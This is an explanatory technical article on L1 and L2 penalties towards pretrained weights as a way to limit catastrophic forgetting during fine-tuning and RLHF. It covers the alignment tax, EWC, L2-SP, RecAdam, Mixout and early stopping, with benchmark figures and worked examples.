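# L1 and L2 penalties towards the starting weights in RLHF: limiting what a model forgets during fine-tuning

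## Fine-tuning, RLHF and the abilities they can erode

A penalty towards the starting weights is an extra term in the loss used to fine-tune a trained neural network. The term grows as the weights move away from their starting values. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weight changes, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares. Both are meant to let the network learn something new without losing much of what it could already do. The idea comes from transfer learning, which reuses a network trained on one task for another. Researchers later applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give the kind of answers people prefer.

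### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Its weights, a list of often billions of numbers written as θ, determine those probabilities. Training changes θ to reduce a loss, a number that falls as the model does better on the training examples. For text, the loss is usually the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss for that token is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

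The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient step moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number. With η = 0.001, a weight of 0.300 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.298. Training repeats this step over many batches of examples.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from weights that earlier training produced. The gradient depends only on the current batch, so if the batch contains only polite answers to English questions, the loss does not rise when the model gets worse at translating French. The steps may then change weights that French translation relied on, and nothing in the loss pushes those weights back.

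### From pretraining to RLHF

Most later work follows the sequence in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The model is first pretrained to predict the next token on a vast amount of internet text. It then goes through instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it trains to reproduce good responses that people have written to prompts. RLHF is the last stage. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), while instruction tuning took 4.9 and the RLHF run 60. The two later stages, which shaped how the model answers, therefore used less than 2 per cent as much computing as pretraining, which gave the model most of its abilities.

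RLHF needs a number for how good a response is, and asking a person every time would be far too slow. A second network, the reward model, supplies the number. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine responses to the same prompt and had them rank the responses. Each ranking yields pairs of a preferred response y_w and a less preferred one y_l to a prompt x, and the reward model r trains on the loss

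−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. A gap of 2 between the two rewards amounts to a prediction that a person will prefer the first response 88 per cent of the time. Only gaps matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The reward is also a rough stand-in for human judgement: in a cross-validation test, reward models picked the preferred response in about 72 per cent of pairs from the labellers they had trained on, and in about 70 per cent from labellers they had not. (The labellers themselves agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so there was not much room to do better.)

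InstructGPT then trained against this reward with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes high-reward responses more probable and low-reward ones less probable. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses θ₀ for the weights after instruction tuning and before RLHF. These are the starting weights for a penalty in RLHF, and instruction tuning has already moved them some way from the pretrained weights.

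### One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues ran their main experiments with a simpler algorithm than PPO, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RSF). Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue". The current model writes four responses, and the reward model scores them. The responses and numbers here are invented:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| A: correct, but full of words like "wavelength" | 0.4 |
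| B: sunlight has many colours, and air scatters the blue around most | 1.7 |
| C: wrong, with the sky as a reflection of the sea | −0.6 |
| D: correct, but breaks off in mid-sentence | 0.1 |

The algorithm keeps response B and discards the other three. It does the same for every other prompt in the batch, then fine-tunes the model on the prompts and the responses it kept. The fine-tuned model generates the responses for the next round. Lin and colleagues found this much more sample-efficient than drawing every response from the starting model.

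The fine-tuning step uses the SFT loss, the average negative log-probability of the target's tokens. For a kept response y with T tokens it is

L_SFT(θ) = −(1/T) Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to token t after the prompt and the earlier tokens. This is the loss of instruction tuning. The only difference is the origin of the target, which the model wrote and the reward model chose, whereas in instruction tuning a person wrote it. The reward of 1.7 appears nowhere in the formula. Once the scores have done the choosing they drop out, and what remains is ordinary supervised learning.

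A weight penalty therefore slots in with very little work:

L(θ) = L_SFT(θ) + λ · distance(θ, θ₀)

The second term depends only on the weights. It requires a stored copy of θ₀ and a choice of the penalty strength λ, but no changes to the sampling or the reward model. It also requires no old training data, which is useful because developers often do not publish their pretraining data.

### Forgetting and the alignment tax

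Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. A common measure is the drop in average benchmark score. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) take the average score on a set of general benchmarks before preference training and subtract the average after it. This average can hide forgetting, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon (2025) counts the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, and separately counts those that changed from wrong to right.

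The alignment tax is the drop in general abilities that comes from training a model to follow human preferences. Askell and colleagues used the term in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), where they tested milder interventions than RLHF. They either put a prompt describing a helpful assistant before the conversation or trained the model to behave as though that prompt were there. They found little or no tax in large models. The term reflects a concern, which Ouyang and colleagues state explicitly, that some developers will skip alignment if it makes a model worse at tasks people care about.

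InstructGPT was the first well-known case of regressions under RLHF. The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and F1 measures an answer's word overlap with a reference answer. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human one.

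| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | After instruction tuning | After RLHF (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 |
| DROP (F1) | few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
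| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 |
| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 |

The losses on SQuADv2 and translation are large, and most of them appear only after RLHF. Zero-shot DROP is different: about four fifths of its fall is already there after instruction tuning. A penalty that refers to the instruction-tuned weights could not have prevented that part, however strong it was. (The middle column is only an approximate starting point for the last one. Ouyang and colleagues began PPO from a separate instruction-tuned model, which they had trained for fewer passes and with some pretraining text mixed in.)

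The instruction-tuned model evidently kept its ability on DROP despite that early fall, because with a few solved examples in the prompt it scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3. One likely explanation for the fall is that the reference answers are very short ("25 to 44", say), so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences scores badly until the examples show it the expected form. After RLHF the few-shot score falls too, which is harder to explain by format. Lin and colleagues call the alignment tax "inherently a catastrophic forgetting issue". That seems fair for much of the table, but apparently not for the early fall on DROP.

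Not every score fell. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, the zero-shot score rose from 56.3 to 70.4 per cent. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text back into the RLHF run, the model recovered much of what it had lost on SQuADv2 and translation.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and more recent measurements range from a clear loss to none. Kim and colleagues trained two models from 2024 on human preferences about harmlessness, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The average over five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, code and mathematics fell from 76.86 to 71.44 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 81.52 to 80.03 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With a random 5 per cent of the preference data, the Llama model lost 1.08 points instead of 5.42, and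 still made about four fifths of the gain in agreement with human preferences. Much of the loss in the full run therefore came with little extra alignment.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared two reinforcement-learning runs that used the same amount of compute, one with the original data mix and one with 5 per cent of it replaced by alignment-focused data. The model trained with the alignment data did as well or better on every capability test. It scored 76.2 against 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 30.5 against 23.4 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Unlike in the InstructGPT comparison, both models had gone through the extra training. The result therefore shows that the alignment data did not lower scores relative to the data it replaced, but not whether either model lost abilities it had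 before the run. The remaining 95 per cent of the mix may also have helped to keep other skills in use.

Measuring what fine-tuning erodes can be awkward. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to answer in a shorter, plainer style, using supervised training on 519 examples and no RLHF. One test used questions about social groups where the context doesn't settle the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". Over three runs, the fine-tuned model gave a definite answer 0.82 percentage points more often on average, a small regression. When Han trained on the same prompts with the teacher model's original long responses, the rate instead fell by 1.53 points.

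A second test looked much worse. The share of answers about securities that included the expected risk warnings fell by about 22 points. But the typical response had shrunk from more than 1,300 characters to 152, and when Han fixed the length for both models most of the gap went away: at 200 characters or fewer there was no detectable difference. The fine-tuned model said less, and the warnings were among the things it left out. (Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced the responses in this second test, so the figures are provisional.)

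### Closeness in weights and closeness in outputs

Training can keep a model near its starting point by limiting how far its weights move, as the L1 and L2 penalties do, or how far its outputs move. RLHF usually limits the outputs with a KL penalty, which compares the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the same text. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Many weights can change without affecting the outputs at all, as when two internal units of a network swap places along with all their connections, while a small change to a few sensitive weights can alter the outputs a great deal. An output penalty measures changes in what users see, but only on the prompts used in training. A weight penalty covers the whole network whatever the prompts are, but it does not distinguish harmful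 changes from harmless ones.

The InstructGPT PPO runs in the table already had an output penalty, which penalized the model at every token for departing from the instruction-tuned model's probabilities, but the regressions still happened. Ouyang and colleagues then tried 100 times the default penalty on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, this time with the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference. Performance on SQuADv2 and DROP still had not recovered, and the reward had dropped significantly. A plausible reason is that the training prompts came from OpenAI's API customers, who mostly wanted text generated or questions answered, so the penalty was rarely applied to the kinds of reading comprehension and translation tasks where the model was getting worse.

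## 2017–2018: penalising distance from the starting weights

Fine-tuning often came with a weight penalty well before RLHF, but that penalty measured how far the weights were from zero. This is weight decay, and it changes the loss to

L(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights. (The L2 formulas in this section include a factor of ½, which cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating a square. A strength of 0.01 here equals 0.005 in the plain form λ‖θ‖².) The gradient of the added term is λθ, so a gradient step becomes

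θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ − η ∇L(θ)

Every step shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the fraction is one ten-thousandth, so a weight that receives no gradient from the task falls to 37 per cent of its starting value after 10,000 steps.

Weight decay makes sense for a network that starts from small random weights, because keeping the weights small limits how closely the network can fit chance patterns in a small training set. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, thought it inconsistent in fine-tuning, where people start from pretrained weights because they already hold something useful, and weight decay then drives the network away from them. Nothing counters the decay in weights that the new task doesn't use, and the old task may depend on those weights.

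Their alternative is L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ_S − θ₀,S‖² + (β/2) ‖θ_new‖²

Here θ_S contains the weights shared with the pretrained network, θ₀,S contains their starting values, and θ_new contains the weights of any newly added layers. An image classifier needs a new final layer whenever the set of classes changes. That layer starts from random values, which aren't worth preserving, so ordinary decay towards zero is appropriate. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds no layers, so the last term disappears.

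Statisticians had pulled estimates towards chosen values for decades. In a longer journal version, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2020), in *A baseline regularization scheme for transfer learning with convolutional neural networks*, used a simple linear regression to work out when the starting weights are a better reference than zero. Suppose the ideal weights for the new task are θ* and the penalty pulls towards some reference r. The variance of the estimate, which comes from noise in the training data, shrinks by the factor 1/(1 + λ)² wherever r is. The squared systematic error is

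(λ/(1 + λ))² ‖r − θ*‖²

so the choice of reference matters only through its distance from θ*. The starting weights are the better choice if they are closer than zero is to what the new task needs. That is likely when the old and new tasks are related, but nothing guarantees it.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Like L2-SP, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises distance from the starting weights, but it penalises changes more heavily in the weights that matter most for the old task, whereas L2-SP treats all weights equally. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), about a year before L2-SP, and a journal version followed in 2017. They considered a network that has learned task A, ending at weights θ₀, and must now learn task B without going back to the data for A.

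Their argument treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If the two datasets D_A and D_B are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed, and the last doesn't depend on θ. All the information about task A is therefore in the middle term, the posterior, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights after task A. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it by a Gaussian centred on θ₀, with a separate width for each weight and no correlations between weights. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a parabola, so the approximation turns into a quadratic penalty:

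L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ₀,i)²

A large F_i corresponds to a narrow Gaussian, meaning that task A leaves little freedom in the value of weight i. The values come from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

F_i = average of (∂ log p_θ(y | x) / ∂θ_i)² at θ = θ₀

The average is over inputs x from task A and outputs y, weighted by the probabilities the model gives those outputs. A weight has a large F_i if a small change in it alters those probabilities a lot. Near a minimum of the task A loss, F_i also matches the second derivative of that loss, so it measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away, but computing it takes only first derivatives. If λ = 1 and two weights with F_i = 100 and F_i = 0.01 each move by 0.1, the penalty adds 0.5 to the training loss for the first weight and 0.00005 for the second.

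If every weight has the same importance F_i, the F_i merge into λ and EWC becomes L2-SP, a plain L2 penalty towards θ₀. Unlike L2-SP, EWC needs data from the old task to estimate the F_i.

In one experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the two penalties on tasks made from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each task, they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random order, so each task was as hard as the original but needed a different solution. They trained a small fully connected network on task A, then B, then C. With plain gradient descent, accuracy on A collapsed once training on B began. An L2 penalty of equal strength on every weight preserved much more of A, but the network could no longer learn B properly because the penalty also restricted weights that mattered little for A. With EWC, the network learned B and kept A. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri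 and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, likewise found much less forgetting with EWC than with unpenalised training, but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks.

The importance estimates are far from perfect, though. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to play an Atari game and then added random noise to its weights. As expected, noise concentrated on weights with low F_i hurt the score less than uniform noise. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher matrix, did as much damage as the noise concentrated on low-F_i weights. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

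### L2-SP on photographs

In the MNIST experiment, an equal-strength penalty appeared poorly suited to learning anything new, but the results for L2-SP were much more favourable.

Li and colleagues took ResNets, a standard design for image recognition, pretrained on either ImageNet (a large collection of object photographs) or Places 365 (scenes). They fine-tuned them on Caltech 256 (general objects, with 30 or 60 training images per class), MIT Indoors 67 (indoor scenes), Stanford Dogs 120 (breeds) and Foods 101 (dishes). They chose λ by cross-validation for accuracy on the target task, then repeated each run five times.

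"Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks" compares weight decay and L2-SP with four other penalties. L2-SP-Fisher scales the penalty on each weight by its Fisher information, as EWC does. L1-SP uses an L1 penalty instead, which encourages some weights to stay exactly at their starting values. Group-lasso-SP groups the weights by the output channel of each layer and adds up the unsquared lengths of the groups' updates, so that entire feature detectors can stay frozen. The fourth is a Fisher-weighted form of group-lasso-SP.

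To measure forgetting, they put the original classification layer back on each fine-tuned network and tested it on the source task without retraining. The pretrained networks had scored 54.7 per cent on Places 365 (the source for MIT Indoors) and 76.7 per cent on ImageNet (the source for the others). The accuracy losses below are in percentage points.

| Target dataset | Target accuracy (%): weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP-Fisher | Source accuracy lost: weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP-Fisher |
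|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 256, 30 per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech 256, 60 per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| MIT Indoors 67 | 79.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 66.3 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Foods 101 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 68.6 | 64.5 | 53.2 |

L2-SP beat weight decay on every target, and on all but Foods it also cut the loss on the source task by at least two thirds. So on these tasks there was no trade-off between learning and remembering. The networks that stayed closer to their starting weights were better at the new task as well, probably because the new task had few examples and could reuse most of what the network already knew. (The Dogs figures differ from those of 2018, which were 81.4 per cent for weight decay and 85.1 for L2-SP. The original test images overlapped with ImageNet,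 so the later version used new ones, and the gap more than doubled.)

Foods 101 is the exception. With L2-SP the network lost 64.5 of its 76.7 points on ImageNet, so the penalty gave almost no protection. Li and colleagues suggest that food photographs are so unlike ImageNet that the compromise between the two tasks lies far from the starting weights. Their choice of λ may also have contributed. They selected it only for accuracy on the target task, and a weak penalty may have scored best because Foods has 750 training images per class. The experiment doesn't show how much ImageNet accuracy a stronger penalty would have preserved, or how much it would have lowered accuracy on Foods.

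The Fisher weights brought no gain on the target tasks, but they preserved more of the source task, by 0.4 to 0.6 points on four of the rows and by 11.3 points on Foods. Li and colleagues found that the Fisher values differed widely within the first layers but were fairly even after that, mostly within a factor of ten. L2-SP-Fisher therefore differed from L2-SP mainly in being more conservative in the first layers. The contrast with MNIST probably also comes from the tasks. Shuffling pixels changes what the first layers have to do, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that dissimilar tasks relied on different weights there. Photographs of dogs and living rooms have the same kinds of edges and textures as those in the source datasets.

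The L1 and group-lasso penalties did rather poorly, and on Caltech 256 with Places 365 as the source they did worse than ordinary weight decay. This may have been due more to the optimisation than to the penalties. The gradient of an absolute value jumps at zero, and every weight starts training at that jump because θ = θ₀. Li and colleagues first tried an algorithm designed for such penalties, but it gave worse results, presumably because it had no momentum (a running average of past gradients that speeds up training). They then used a smoothed version of the penalties, but some instability remained. Their results are therefore weak evidence against using L1 with a different optimiser.

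Li and colleagues recommended plain L2-SP as the standard baseline for transfer learning. It matched the Fisher version on the target tasks, was simpler, and added less than 1 per cent to the computation of a training step. It also did better than freezing the first layers and fine-tuning the rest with weight decay, however many layers they froze. In the journal version, they moved from classification to labelling every pixel of a street scene, and L2-SP gave small gains of 0.3 to 1.8 points across six set-ups.

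The advantage of L2-SP depends on the target. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) reports that L2-SP did worse than ordinary weight decay on datasets chosen to be unlike ImageNet, and cites two earlier studies that found the same. This fits the regression analysis, in which a reference far from the ideal weights adds error. The finding also led to a mixed approach, with L2-SP on the lower layers and ordinary decay on the upper ones so that these could specialise.

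### Language models before RLHF

For a language model, estimating the Fisher weights of EWC would take pretraining data, which is often unavailable. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, started from EWC's derivation and dealt with this by treating the importance of all weights as equal. They thus arrived at the L2-SP penalty from the other direction, as a stand-in for the pretraining loss. Their loss at training step t is

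s(t) · L_task(θ) + (1 − s(t)) · (γ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

with s(t) = 1/(1 + e^−k(t − t₀)), which rises from near 0 to near 1 around step t₀. With k = 0.1 and t₀ = 250, the task loss has a weight of less than 1 per cent at step 200 and more than 99 per cent at step 300. By the end of training the penalty has all but vanished.

The RecAdam optimiser modifies Adam to include an L2 penalty towards the starting weights, θ₀. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If the penalty's gradient goes through the same division, weights with large task gradients are pulled less strongly towards θ₀, so the penalty is no longer equal across weights. This problem arises whenever an L2 penalty is added to a loss and the model is trained with Adam. RecAdam avoids it by applying the pull separately, after the division.

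Chen and colleagues tested RecAdam on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, with BERT-base, a 2018 model with about 110 million weights. The average score over eight tasks rose from 83.2 with ordinary fine-tuning to 84.3 with RecAdam. Most of the gain came from the four tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples, where the average rose from 77.0 to 78.7. These RecAdam runs began from random weights, and the penalty pulled the network towards the pretrained ones. When RecAdam started from the pretrained weights instead, it averaged 78.3 on the four small tasks, still above ordinary fine-tuning.

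The study's subtitle refers to "less forgetting", but there is little evidence for this. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting as the Euclidean distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights. The penalty is designed to reduce that distance, so a smaller value shows that the penalty worked, but not whether BERT was any better at what it had learned in pretraining.

Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, reached a similar penalty by a different route. Dropout, a common technique, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which amounts to setting their outgoing weights to zero. Mixout instead resets those outgoing weights to their pretrained values for that step, with probability p, and rescales the mixture so that its average is still θ. The network has to perform well with a random part of itself back at θ₀, which is easier if the rest hasn't moved far. For losses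 that curve upwards everywhere, by at least some amount m, Lee and colleagues proved that

average loss under Mixout ≥ L(θ) + (m/2) · (p/(1 − p)) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The factor p/(1 − p) acts as the penalty strength, rising from 0.11 at p = 0.1 to 1 at p = 0.5. This is only analogous to an L2 penalty, because the formula is a lower bound and the loss of a deep network doesn't curve upwards everywhere.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a small network kept an old ability by training it on one set of handwritten digits, EMNIST Digits, and then fine-tuning it on another, MNIST. Accuracy on EMNIST fell from 99.2 per cent to about 72 per cent with Mixout, and lower still with dropout. Raising p brought the weights closer to their starting values but hardly changed EMNIST accuracy, so even in this small example, reducing the distance did not reliably reduce forgetting. Mixout had a clearer benefit when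 BERT-large was fine-tuned on four small GLUE tasks, where fewer runs failed outright and average scores rose.

All these methods use squared distances. The case for L1 in language models comes from a study of where fine-tuning stores what it teaches, which Lin and colleagues later cited for the L1 penalty in their RLHF experiments. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, took a fine-tuned model and transplanted a few of its weights into the pretrained one:

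θ_graft = θ₀ + m ⊙ δ

Here δ is the update θ − θ₀, m is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Where the mask is 1, the weight keeps its fine-tuned value, and everywhere else it returns to its value in θ₀. To find the mask, they started with the weights that had moved most, then adjusted the selection with 100 gradient steps on the task loss. Without this adjustment, the results were much worse at very small mask sizes.

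With RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, masks covering at most 0.01 per cent of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy on the larger training sets. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the full fine-tuned model scored 92.3 per cent and the graft 92.4. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the full model scored 88.0 per cent and the graft 84.7. Nearly all of the update therefore contributed little to the task. The grafted models were also better calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities more closely matched how often they were right.

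That held for models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW, a version of Adam that is more common than plain gradient descent for language models, they found no small mask that worked well. Adding an L1 penalty on the update, with a strength of 0.001, made small masks work again on both tasks they tried. This suggests that an L1 penalty can concentrate what a model learns in a small number of weights and leave the others almost unchanged. They left a fuller study of the penalty to future work. They measured how well the grafts did the new task, but didn't check whether the penalised models forgot less of what they had learned earlier.

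## What L1 and L2 penalties do to each weight

An L1 penalty can keep many weights exactly at their starting values, while an L2 penalty makes every change smaller without reducing any to zero. Minimizing a simple loss by hand shows why, and also shows why the same penalty can protect one ability well and another badly.

### A loss with one parabola per weight

Near a minimum, a smooth loss looks like a parabola. Suppose that the new task's loss is a separate parabola for each weight:

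L(δ) = ½ Σ_i h_i (δ_i − d_i)²

Here δ_i is the change in weight i since the start of fine-tuning, and d_i is the change that would be best for the new task. The curvature h_i measures how fast the loss rises as δ_i moves away from d_i. At the starting weights, every δ_i is zero and the gradient for weight i is −h_i d_i. Without a penalty, training ends at δ = d.

In a real network the weights interact. This is only a minor complication for the L2 penalty, because we can always switch to coordinates, each a combination of weights, in which the curvatures separate and the sum of squares stays the same. Switching coordinates this way generally changes the sum of absolute values, so the L1 solution below holds only if the weights themselves don't interact.

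Start with the L2 penalty, again with a factor of ½, so that the added term is (λ/2)‖δ‖². At the minimum the derivative is zero, which means h_i(δ_i − d_i) + λδ_i = 0, and therefore

δ_i = d_i · h_i / (h_i + λ)

With λ = 1, a weight with h_i = 4 moves 80 per cent of the way from its starting value to the best value for the new task, a weight with h_i = 1 moves half of the way, and a weight with h_i = 0.01 moves about 1 per cent of the way.

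The L1 penalty adds λ‖δ‖₁, whose slope is λ however far the weight has moved. The solution is

δ_i = sign(d_i) · max(|d_i| − λ/h_i, 0)

The L1 penalty reduces the size of each change by a fixed amount, λ/h_i, stopping at zero. A weight therefore stays at its starting value when its gradient there, h_i|d_i|, is at most λ in magnitude. With h_i = 1 and λ = 1, L1 reduces a change of 0.5 to zero and a change of 10 to 9, while L2 halves both.

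Some implementations add the unsquared length, λ‖δ‖, as the penalty. This penalty also has a threshold, but it applies to the whole model at once. Let g be the gradient of the task loss at θ₀. A small step of length ε lowers the task loss by at most about ε‖g‖ and adds ελ to the penalty, so if λ is at least ‖g‖, no small step lowers the total loss and the whole model stays at θ₀. This is exact in the parabola model. Below the threshold, the unsquared penalty gives the same solutions as a squared penalty of strength λ/‖δ‖, so both penalties produce the same path of solutions, with different values of λ along it.

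A value of λ therefore means little without the form of the penalty. Suppose each of 7 billion weights has changed by 0.0001. Then ‖δ‖₁ is 700,000, ‖δ‖² is 70 and ‖δ‖ is about 8.4. The force on each weight is λ under L1, 0.0001λ under squared L2 with the factor of ½, and about 0.000012λ under unsquared L2.

### A worked example

In an example with two weights, h = (4, 1) and d = (1, 1). Both weights need the same change to fit the new task, but an error in the first raises the loss four times as much as an equal error in the second. Before training, the new-task loss is 2.5.

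Suppose also that an old ability was at its best at θ₀ and worsens as the weights move:

forgetting = ½ Σ_i f_i δ_i²

with f = (1, 9), so that the old ability is much more sensitive to the second weight. (If the ability was not at its best at θ₀, the formula needs another term, proportional to δ, and a small move in the right direction would improve it.) With λ = 1 the results are:

| Penalty | Update δ | New-task loss | Forgetting |
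|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0 | 5 |
| L2 | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.205 | 1.445 |
| L1 | (0.75, 0) | 0.625 | 0.281 |

With L2, the model loses 8 per cent of the improvement on the new task and avoids 71 per cent of the forgetting. With L1, it loses 25 per cent and avoids 94 per cent. These trade-offs are good, but only because the weight that matters most to the old ability happens to matter least to the new task. Neither penalty uses f, so neither adjusts when this is not the case.

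Model averaging is a useful comparison because it scales every weight's change by the same factor. It trains without a penalty and then keeps a fraction α of the update d, so δ = αd. In the example, the new-task loss is 2.5(1 − α)² and the forgetting is 5α². To match L2's new-task loss of 0.205, α must be about 0.714, and the forgetting is then about 2.55, compared with 1.445 for L2.

Swapping the sensitivities, so that f = (9, 1), leaves the L2 solution unchanged but raises its forgetting to 3.005. Averaging still gives a forgetting of about 2.55, so it is now the better method. The next table compares the methods at strengths that give each a new-task loss of 0.205.

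| Method | Forgetting, f = (1, 9) | Forgetting, f = (9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, α ≈ 0.714 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| L2, λ = 1 | 1.45 | 3.01 |
| L1, λ ≈ 0.573 | 1.19 | 3.39 |
| L2 weighted by f | 1.06 | 2.50 |

Both plain penalties mainly restrict changes to the weights with low curvature. This helps when the old ability depends on those weights and hurts when it depends on the others. The effect is stronger for L1 than for L2 here, so L1 can help or hurt more. If all the h_i are equal, L2 multiplies every change by the same fraction h/(h + λ), so its path coincides with the averaging line. L1 still differs from averaging then, because it removes small changes first.

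The last row of the table uses the penalty (λ/2) Σ f_i δ_i², which gives

δ_i = d_i · h_i / (h_i + λf_i)

With this penalty, training minimises the new-task loss plus λ times the forgetting. No other update can reduce one of the two without increasing the other, because its total would then be lower. As λ varies, the solutions trace the whole Pareto front of this model. EWC has the same goal but uses Fisher estimates in place of the true f_i.

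The formula also shows that plain L2 lies on the front if the f_i are all equal, and that averaging lies on it if the f_i are proportional to the h_i. Averaging comes so close to the best value with f = (9, 1) and h = (4, 1) because their proportions are fairly similar. For a real language model, nobody knows the f_i for every ability that users might want to keep, so we can only find out which method does better by measuring.

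### Early stopping as an unwritten penalty

A short training run also keeps weights near their starting values. With small gradient steps and no penalty, each weight in the model moves as

δ_i = d_i (1 − e^(−h_i t))

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The shape is close to that of the L2 solution with λ = 1/t. When h_i t is 0.1, the weight has made 9.5 per cent of its change, against 9.1 per cent under the penalty. At h_i t = 1 the figures are 63 and 50 per cent. A run of 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 therefore acts roughly like a penalty with λ = 0.1, and a run ten times as long acts like one with λ = 0.01.

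*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves how closely early stopping matches an L2 penalty in linear regression. The expected error from stopping at time t is at most 1.69 times that of the L2 solution with λ = 1/t. If both methods are tuned optimally, the ratio of their errors, averaged over possible true weights, is between 1 and 1.22. The proof assumes training starts from weights of zero, but it also applies to fine-tuning if all weights are measured from θ₀.

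No single λ makes an L2 penalty equal to early stopping. Ali and colleagues show that stopping at time t is the same as an L2 penalty whose strength differs by direction, h_i/(e^(h_i t) − 1) in our notation. This strength is lower where curvature is higher, so early stopping favours changes to high-curvature weights even more than plain L2 does. In the worked example, stopping when the new-task loss reaches 0.205 results in forgetting of 1.14 for f = (1, 9) and 3.55 for f = (9, 1).

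Momentum changes how training time converts to an L2 penalty. In *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022) match stopping at time t to a penalty of strength λ when t = √(2/λ), with an error at most 1.54 times the error under the penalty. Doubling the training time then cuts the equivalent λ to a quarter, rather than to a half as it does without momentum.

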